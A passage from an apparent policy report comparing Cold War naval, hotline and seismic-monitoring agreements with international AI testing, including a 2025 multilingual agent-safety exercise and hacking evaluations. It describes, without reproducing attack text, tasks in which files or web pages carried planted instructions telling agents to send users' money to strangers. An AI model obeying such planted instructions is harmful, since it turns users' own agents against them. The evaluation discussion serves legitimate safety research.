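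Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main reason the United States and the Soviet Union reached the agreement. A collision among crowded fleets could draw in nearby ships faster than either government could react, and both countries had large nuclear arsenals. They also note that by 1970 the two countries were spying on each other at sea in much the same way, so each had vulnerable ships to protect.

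Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. The hardest question was how close ships and aircraft could come to the other side's. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed limit, but the Americans refused, partly because they gathered intelligence by getting close and partly because they feared setting a precedent for law of the sea negotiations. They also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The Soviets dropped their demand in return for a committee to study distances, and the two sides signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit.

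### How the agreement worked

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, an American carrier had to signal when it was about to launch aircraft, and a Soviet destroyer shadowing it had to keep clear. The destroyer's crew could not aim guns or missile launchers at the carrier, shine lights on its bridge or launch objects towards it. Pilots on both sides had to avoid mock attacks and aerobatics over the other's ships. Crews used the international code of signals and some special signals, including one for "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". Each country normally gave three to five days' warning of dangerous activities it planned at sea.

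If the destroyer broke the rules, the US Navy raised the matter with the Soviet naval attaché, who represented his navy at the embassy in Washington. The Soviet navy likewise took its complaints to the American attaché in Moscow. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) quotes the clause that set up this direct exchange of information between the navies.

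Delegations from the two navies met annually to review the past year's incidents. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes much of the agreement's success to the fact that naval officers, rather than career diplomats, ran it. The navies also kept individual cases largely out of the press, which made it easier to admit mistakes. According to Winkler, Soviet delegates often admitted theirs.

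The first review, in Washington in 1973, began badly because an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Winkler recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that the American admiral, John Weinel, told his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and afterwards praised Weinel's honesty. The meeting led to a protocol that banned mock attacks on merchant ships. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

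The agreement reached the fourth step of the scale, a duty the other side can check, without inspectors, because a crew could see for itself whether a Soviet gun was pointing at it. The agreement was weaker on the second step, because it set no fixed distances and each captain had to judge what keeping "well clear" meant.

### What the numbers show

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), citing an earlier article, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. The agreement can't be credited with the whole drop. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had also fallen sharply from late 1968 through 1969, when there was no agreement, and then risen again in 1970. Relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972, which would have encouraged restraint anyway.

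The count also depends on crews filing reports. In a 2022 message, the U.S. Navy complained that crews often did not, leaving "an incomplete picture" for the yearly review.

Cases where one navy complained and the other changed its behaviour provide better evidence. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers objected. Lehman had an interest in praising the arrangement, but he belonged to an administration that was generally hostile to Moscow.

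### Afghanistan, a shot-down airliner and Ukraine

In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Some American officials wanted to postpone the agreement's review, due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that a delay would let the Soviet side say that Washington had broken the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went but turned down the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

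In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped. An American admiral who attended the 1984 review found the Soviet delegates unusually open about what their ships had done.

The agreement worked less well when the two governments disagreed about where ships had a right to be. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through waters off Crimea. The governments settled the dispute in 1989 with a separate statement on the law, in which Moscow accepted that warships could pass without permission.

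After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted contact between the two armed forces. In April 2016 Russian attack jets repeatedly flew past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, once coming within about 30 feet by an American official's estimate. Stars and Stripes (2016) reports that the two navies reaffirmed the agreement that June, but the close passes continued. The navies reviewed incidents every summer until 2019, missed 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

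The historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that Russian officials again asked for fixed distance limits. He suggests that Washington should reconsider because radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has passed the durability test of ten years and one serious crisis several times over. Since 2014, it has done more to keep officers talking to each other than to keep Russian pilots at a distance. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the US Navy was still telling its crews to report incidents for the yearly review.

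### The 1963 hotline

The best-known Cold War channel served heads of government. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to pass through embassies, coders and translators. Near the end, Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August.

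The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, although films usually show a red telephone. Each leader wrote in his own language, which gave translators a text to work from and gave the other side time to think before answering. Operators sent test messages every hour.

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to the area to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The two governments used the hotline again during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

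### Washington and Beijing at sea

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It provided for regular meetings like those held with the Soviet Union but had no detailed rules of manoeuvre. Redden and Saunders write that American officers came to the meetings to discuss how ships and aircraft should avoid each other, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

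On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. The governments discussed the collision at a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September, but military contacts were suspended for more than a year.

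In 2014 China, the United States and other Pacific countries adopted a voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which covers safe speeds, distances and the language crews should use. Marine Link reports that US military officials thought the code had helped prevent further incidents as severe as those of 2013 and 2014. Chinese and American ships practised using it during an anti-piracy exercise, so agreeing on signals was not the main difficulty.

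The two defence ministries also set up a dedicated telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

In 1980 American officers went to Moscow despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, because they treated the agreement's review as a way to handle bad relations. Chinese officials tend to treat good relations as a condition for such talks, according to Redden and Saunders.

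More fundamentally, the United States and China disagree about whether American ships and planes should be there at all. Much of the American surveillance is in China's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and minerals. Washington says any navy may operate there. Beijing considers the surveillance hostile and illegal, so it has little reason to want rules that make it safer, especially since a rule on how close a fighter may come to a spy plane implies that the spy plane may be there.

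Redden and Saunders argue that Chinese harassment was meant to reduce American surveillance by making it riskier. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more". This approach was too risky for the Soviet navy because the Americans could harass its spy ships in return. In 2012 China had few comparable operations near the United States to protect.

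Some Americans also opposed modelling a US-China agreement more closely on the 1972 one. Pedrozo, a former navy lawyer, feared that Beijing would use the negotiations to demand fixed distances, which could push American surveillance away from China's coast. He also noted that by 2009 most of the harassment came from civilian agencies, cargo ships and fishing boats, which an agreement between navies would not cover.

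Redden and Saunders expected China's interests to move closer to America's within 10 to 15 years, as its navy grew and sailed farther from home. The Chinese navy now has more ships than the American one, but the unanswered call of 2023 suggests that this growth has not been enough to change Beijing's attitude to crisis communication.

### What a channel for AI incidents could borrow

The 1972 agreement worked partly because the people on both sides did the same job. For AI, that would mean specialists who investigate computer intrusions, each with a named counterpart in the other country, as the attachés had. They would also need regular contact. Hourly test messages kept the hotline ready, and a fixed yearly review provided a forum for the Harlan County complaints. If officials used an AI channel only in emergencies, they would have to learn how to use it during one.

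Agreed signals would help as well. Naval signals let a captain tell another what his ship was doing without revealing why. Officials could translate a short list of AI notices in advance, including a request to keep records.

The comparison fails because AI incidents leave less shared evidence. When two ships nearly collided, both crews saw it and knew the other's flag, and someone often had a photograph. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network doesn't show which country it came from, and its traffic may arrive through rented servers in a third country. The victim might not notice for months. Only the developer would have the agent's instructions and the log of its actions.

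Governments also have less control over AI companies than over their own warships. Navies could order captains to follow the 1972 rules, but the American government would need a law or a contract to make an AI company report an incident promptly. Pedrozo's objection about fishing boats applies here, because an agreement between two governments does little about private actors that neither government has instructed.

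Either government could also pass off spying as an accident, and neither is likely to discuss its spying with the other. The 1972 negotiators left out submarines and still reached a useful agreement on ships and aircraft. An AI channel would probably have to leave out deliberate hacking, and its staff would then have to decide which intrusions were deliberate.

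## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Government AI institutes try to find out what a model can do before it causes an incident, and since November 2024 a group of them has done part of this work together. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group wants to agree on how to measure advanced AI but has no authority over the companies that build it.

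### The network and its members

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK technology department (DSIT 2025). The American member had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, so the new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The network continued after the change of US president that ended the Geneva talks with China.

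Since then the members have mostly written guidance. After a meeting in San Diego that December, they published eight points of consensus on testing and five open questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should state their uncertainty and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. They left open how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), guidance on testing agents comes next.

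Some members, including Britain's renamed institute, have moved closer to their national security services. Since April 2024, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has assessed whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, Asia Society reports. It does this work in a Top Secret environment. CAISI, the American centre in the network, works with security agencies on the classified hacking tests that the June 2026 executive order introduced. Officials cannot share classified work in an exercise with nine other members, and the network has relied mainly on public test questions.

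The American government also has its own aims in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Few other members would describe technical work such as a statistics workshop in those terms, but they still work with CAISI.

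### The 2025 test of AI agents

Network members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. One of these examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The third exercise was the first on agents, and the members published its results in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

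Nine of the ten members joined the two-part exercise. The United States did not, though the others used a version of one hacking test that CAISI had written.

| | Fraud and data leaks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institute | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested | A larger closed model (A) and a smaller open one (B) | Two open models (E and F) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 puzzles from Cybench and 79 from Intercode |
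| Who ran the tests | Singapore | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Scoring | Human readers, compared with two AI judges | Whether the agent found a hidden piece of text |
| Attempts per task | One | Ten |

The fraud and leak tasks came in three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they sent no real money and posted no real tweets.

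The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore then ran the tests on its Moonshot software, which is unrelated to the Chinese AI company of the same name. Staff at the other institutes read the agents' records in the languages they knew and marked each as a pass, a fail or impossible to judge. Two other AI models separately marked the same records.

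### What the institutes found, and where they disagreed

Model A behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across languages. Model B did so in about 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35. In the previous exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the best results were about 99 per cent. Seah and colleagues caution that the models and tasks were different, so the gap suggests that agents are harder to make safe but does not measure how much harder.

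Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human readers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, a user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the human readers, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied only on an AI judge could therefore report quite different safety scores from one that used human readers.

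Human readers also disagreed over whether an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name has leaked it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some forced a verdict on unclear cases and others left them out. France's institute thought one question in the judges' instructions was pointless, because the testers already knew what kind of task each one was, so it wrote its own version. Even the English baseline is uncertain, because Model A's pass rate is 57.1 per cent in the Canadian appendix and 60 per cent in the French one.

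In the Canadian analysis, both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. After reading the records, the Canadian researchers concluded that the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and they expect the models to become less safe as their Farsi improves. If a test counts a failure to carry out planted instructions as safe behavior, scores would fall as models become more capable, and officials could mistake the drop for a failure of safeguards.

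For the hacking puzzles, the three institutes began with the same setup, which limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and let the agent run system commands and Python programs. They then changed one setting at a time. Colleagues in Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The choice of puzzles affected success rates far more than any setting did. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about 68 per cent of attempts at the Intercode puzzles and 11 per cent at the harder Cybench ones. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although Model E had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. Model E tended to repeat plans that had already failed, while Model F often gave up.

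Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. Model F's settings blocked its least likely words, which probably explains the difference. The study's closing summary swaps the two models by mistake, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle told the agent to open a file called encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of its ten attempts to fail. Signs of broken test environments appeared in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. A better model might have found a way round these faults, but the faults probably made both models look weaker than they were. Seah and colleagues advise testers to try out settings on a few tasks first, to set token limits beyond the point where more tokens help,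 and to check that every task is solvable.

### A British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for hacking ability, without the rest of their network. CAISI (2026) published preliminary results a week after the model's release.

The first test used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

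The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated company had no staff defending it, so the test is evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, badly protected networks once it is inside them, but it provides little evidence about well-guarded ones.

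The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' skills, but not how well each country's safeguards protect the public.

### Why testers get different results

Two competent institutes can test the same model and report different numbers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the NAAIMES network, explains many of the reasons.

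- **Prompts.** A question worded badly for one model may hide an ability that a different wording would reveal.
- **Effort.** Models generally do better when testers let them reason for longer or try again.
- **Hosting.** Companies that run the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can read, which changes what it can do.
- **Safeguards.** A model that refuses a task scores zero, even if it knows how to do it.
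- **Counting.** A tester can report the average over all attempts or count a task as solved after a single success.

The choice of how to score repeated attempts can change a result a great deal. In the 2025 exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not others. Someone worried about attackers would count all 45 as solved, since an attacker can keep trying, while a company that wanted a reliable assistant would look at the average across attempts.

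The members recommend that testers always score answers the same way, but they allow prompts to vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Drawing out a model's full ability, known as elicitation, takes skill and money. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will overstate the model's ability. The guidance suggests setting aside 20 to 30 per cent of the questions and not looking at them until the end.

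All this makes a shared threshold hard to apply without a shared method. Suppose Arden and Belmar, the two imaginary governments whose threshold was one success in ten attempts, applied it to the simulated company network. Kimi K3 would be exactly at the threshold. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, a second institute that ran ten attempts would see no successes about 35 per cent of the time, since 0.9 to the power of ten is about 0.35. It would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A lower token limit would make it more likely to see none. Arden could ban the model and Belmar approve it, even if both governments followed their agreement honestly.

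The network's guidance on a common method covers tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. These are the most relevant to biological misuse and loss of control.

Secrecy also limits joint testing, because publishing the questions in a test about weapons could help someone build one. Canada's institute recommends being open about methods while withholding such sensitive material. That is reasonable, but a government that cannot see the questions has to trust the result.

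### China and the network

China is not a member of the network. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched around the Paris summit of February 2025. Andrew Yao and Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan were among its backers. According to Asia Society, the association is a network of existing institutions and does not test models, although several of its members do. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for an American agency.

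American officials have tested Chinese models without Chinese partners and have used the results as warnings. When NIST published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese. It later judged DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

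The measurements may well be sound, but Chinese officials have little reason to accept them from a government that uses them to argue against buying Chinese products. A former American diplomat complains in Just Security that testing of Chinese models has been too slow and sporadic, and that Chinese developers escape the scrutiny American companies receive. Britain's institute had published no standalone assessment of a Chinese model before Kimi K3.

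The testing exchange that Scott Bessent expects from the US-China dialogue could narrow this gap, because governments can compare methods without opening their models to each other or admitting foreign inspectors. The network's guidance is already public, so Chinese institutes could start from it. Each country could then run the same test on the same open model and compare scores, as the British, European and Australian teams did with Models E and F. If the scores differed, both sides would learn something about their methods.

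It is less clear who would do this work. CAISI has technical staff but no authority over releases, and the Chinese association has no laboratory of its own. Access would also be unequal, since American testers can download most leading Chinese models while Chinese testers cannot download the leading American ones. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

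Hacking would be a poor subject for the first exchange because each side suspects the other of doing it. Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because neither government wants third parties to gain abilities in these areas. Exchanging methods looks achievable, but exchanging results looks much less so because some of the best American evidence on these risks is classified.

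### Tests that depend on permission

Critics object that government testing depends on the goodwill of the companies being tested. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntarily let CAISI evaluate advanced models, but a company could withdraw without breaking any law, and CAISI cannot block a release. Even willing companies can offer access that is too narrow to answer the question, a problem summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the way it hosted the model limited testers to a few tests.

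Access also depends on politics. The White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why in a letter that relied largely on press reports. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared the following month, so any pause was incomplete. Such frequent changes of leadership make it hard for other governments to plan a joint programme with the centre.

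Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that it has let officials examine unreleased models, which no American law would have let them do. Joint tests on open models also don't need any company's permission, and the methods will still be useful if governments later make testing compulsory. The EU has already started to do so. Its AI Office is both a member of the network and a regulator, and the EU Code of Practice requires companies' evaluations to be reproducible.

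This argument defends the network's work on methods well, but it is weaker on safety. The 2025 exercise tested anonymous models to learn about testing, and no company had to change anything when agents failed more than half the tasks.

### On the four steps

The institutes have reached the third step, a shared practice. They have run the same tests, argued over the scores and written down some of what they learned, which is more than governments have done on DNA screening or incident alerts. They still have not completed the second step, because members share definitions of testing terms but have not agreed on a score at which a model counts as dangerous.

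Members of the network have not accepted any obligations that other members can verify. A government could leave, or keep its best tests secret, without breaking a promise. The closest thing to verification is that an institute can repeat another's published test on an open model and see whether the results match. This practice could help if governments later reach an agreement that needs verifying, much as seismologists' joint trials helped before there was a comprehensive nuclear test ban to verify.

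## Seismic monitoring and the nuclear test bans

Sensitive instruments in other countries can record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion. In 1958, scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West first met to work out how to use such recordings to monitor a test ban. Their governments did not finish a ban on underground tests until 1996, and it is still not in force, but the monitoring network that scientists designed for it has been running since 2000.

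### The Geneva conference of 1958

American diplomats wanted a working control system before any agreement, while Soviet diplomats wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on how to monitor a ban. Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve political problems but eventually gave way, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

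Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. Sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the air or the sea, but a deep underground explosion traps its debris and can be detected only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of earthquakes. One clue is the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on every side, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. To use this clue, the experts wanted at least five stations to record a clear signal from each disturbance.

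That requirement largely determined the size of the network. Scoville reports in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, that the Western delegates first calculated they would need about 650 stations to police explosions of one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The Soviet delegates proposed 100. The Western side then suggested a threshold of five kilotons, which reduced its figure to between 160 and 170.

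The Soviet delegates accepted that figure just before the conference ended, although it meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 staff each. They also accepted inspections of suspicious sites. Scoville noticed that they had pressed for a more sensitive system than the West wanted, and concluded that they did not plan to cheat. His reasoning is persuasive, since a government planning secret tests would have preferred the weaker system.

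### The split of 1959

The Geneva experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. The United States carried out more in October 1958, and five produced useful seismic records. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva report had assumed.

When the two sides met again in November 1959, much of the argument was about a formula relating an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its magnitude *M*. Magnitude measures the strength of the seismic signal on a logarithmic scale, so one extra unit means a signal ten times as strong.

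- American version: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y
- Soviet version: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons. For one kiloton they give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2, and the difference matters because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would produce a stronger signal than a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

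Both sides started from the same five explosions. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded as unreliable two Californian stations with low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away. For a 22-kiloton test called Blanca, the Soviet average magnitude was 5.1 and the American one 4.8. The American statistician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. The two sides also quarrelled over the American seismograph, which did not match the 1958 specification, although the head of the American delegation pointed out that no existing instrument did. *Seismograph diplomacy* describes how stations around the world used instruments with different ranges, which made their records hard to compare.

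Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The American physicist Hans Bethe supported a test ban but defended a theory that damaged its prospects. According to the theory, a country could reduce a test's seismic signal, perhaps by a factor of up to 300, by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

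Barth saw no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough to support either reading, and later work fits his explanation. A 1981 Nevada formula gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two 1959 values. The formula applies to explosions below the water table, so it doesn't settle which side was closer about the 1958 tests.

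### A treaty without underground tests

Moscow would accept at most two or three inspections a year to check for underground tests, and Washington wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished it in 12 days. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

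The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the United States and the Soviet Union could already detect each other's explosions without on-site inspections. It ended fallout from American and Soviet tests, but the National Security Archive points out that it also made underground testing routine.

### How magnitude gives yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. To enforce it, a government had to measure the other side's explosions as well as detect them. The formula for estimating an explosion's size from seismic readings therefore mattered even more than it had in 1959, and the right formula depends on where the bomb goes off.

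Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one relation for the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and another for Nevada:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum.

1. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176.
2. The Semipalatinsk formula gives 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, a magnitude of 6.08.
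3. An American analyst who reads this signal with the Nevada formula subtracts 3.92 from 6.082 and divides by 0.81, which gives 2.669.
4. Ten to the power of 2.669 is about 467.

The analyst would report a test of roughly 470 kilotons, three times the limit, even though the Soviet Union had complied with it. The same bomb in Nevada would have registered only about magnitude 5.7. Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute the difference to variation in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the seismic waves' energy than the old, stable rock beneath Kazakhstan.

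An early hint of this came in 1960, when Soviet delegates reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced a signal as large as five kilotons would have produced under the conditions of the Rainier test. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped develop the muffling theory, refused to accept the report because the delegates gave no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues now find the report understandable.

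By the 1980s American officials allowed for the geology, and the dispute was over how large the correction should be. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula gives 264 kilotons. Subtracting 0.4 gives the correct 150, and subtracting 0.5 gives 113. A difference of a few tenths could therefore decide whether the Soviet Union seemed to be cheating.

In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests had likely violated the 150-kiloton limit. The treaty that set the limit was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in 1986, which weakened the charge but did not end the argument.

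Even the right formula leaves a margin of error. At Semipalatinsk, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, so a legal test could look like one of 200 kilotons. To narrow that margin, American seismologists needed to know the yields of some Soviet explosions, but those yields were secret.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1987 senior specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They designed two explosions, one at each country's test site, which both sides would measure on the spot, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) said scientists from both countries would measure the yields and discuss the results. The second took place at Semipalatinsk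 on 14 September.

The Americans' preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how quickly the undamaged part got shorter. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so analysts could estimate the yield from its speed. The measurement didn't depend on the geology between the test site and a distant seismometer, though analysts still had to know the properties of the rock around the bomb.

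The White House called the method nonintrusive in its September statement and hoped the Soviet Union would accept its routine use, according to the Reagan Library. The physicist Lamb considered it more intrusive than seismic methods, and he was right, because a foreign team has to work at the host's test site before the explosion. But the hosts were willing to accept that for an agreed event, and the foreign team did not need to see the bomb's design.

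The two presidents signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the threshold treaty came into force that December, 16 years after its signing. It had reached the fourth step on the scale. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, so Washington gained the right to measure large Soviet explosions only after Soviet testing had ended.

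### Practising on earthquakes

After a meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional conferences would achieve little and that they wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva set one up in July 1976, according to *The GSE Story* by Console (2025), who was the group's Italian member.

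Participants in the Group of Scientific Experts included the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan. The group had to specify a network of stations, a way of exchanging data and the centres that would process it, but did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable. North and Stead write in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that over 50 countries eventually took part and that every report needed unanimous agreement.

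The group ran three worldwide trials, mainly using natural earthquakes. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, by Romney, Huszar and colleagues, describes the first, and a 1991 report to the Conference on Disarmament covers the second.

| Trial | Countries | Data exchanged | Processing centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 37 | Measurements that analysts read from the recordings, sent by telex | Washington, Moscow, Stockholm |
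| April to June 1991 | 34 | Measurements and sections of the recordings | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington |
| 1995 to 2000 | More than 50 | Continuous recordings | Arlington, Virginia |

Earthquakes were a good choice for the trials because scientists could practise on them without accusing anyone. The trials also exposed problems that would have been hard to settle in a crisis. In 1991 the four centres produced lists of events that were very difficult to reconcile, so the group decided to have one centre. In 1996 two teams of analysts in Arlington worked through the same data separately, and their results differed mainly for the weakest events. Scientists could then say how far two competent teams would disagree, and about which signals, instead of arguing about who was biased, as they had in 1959.

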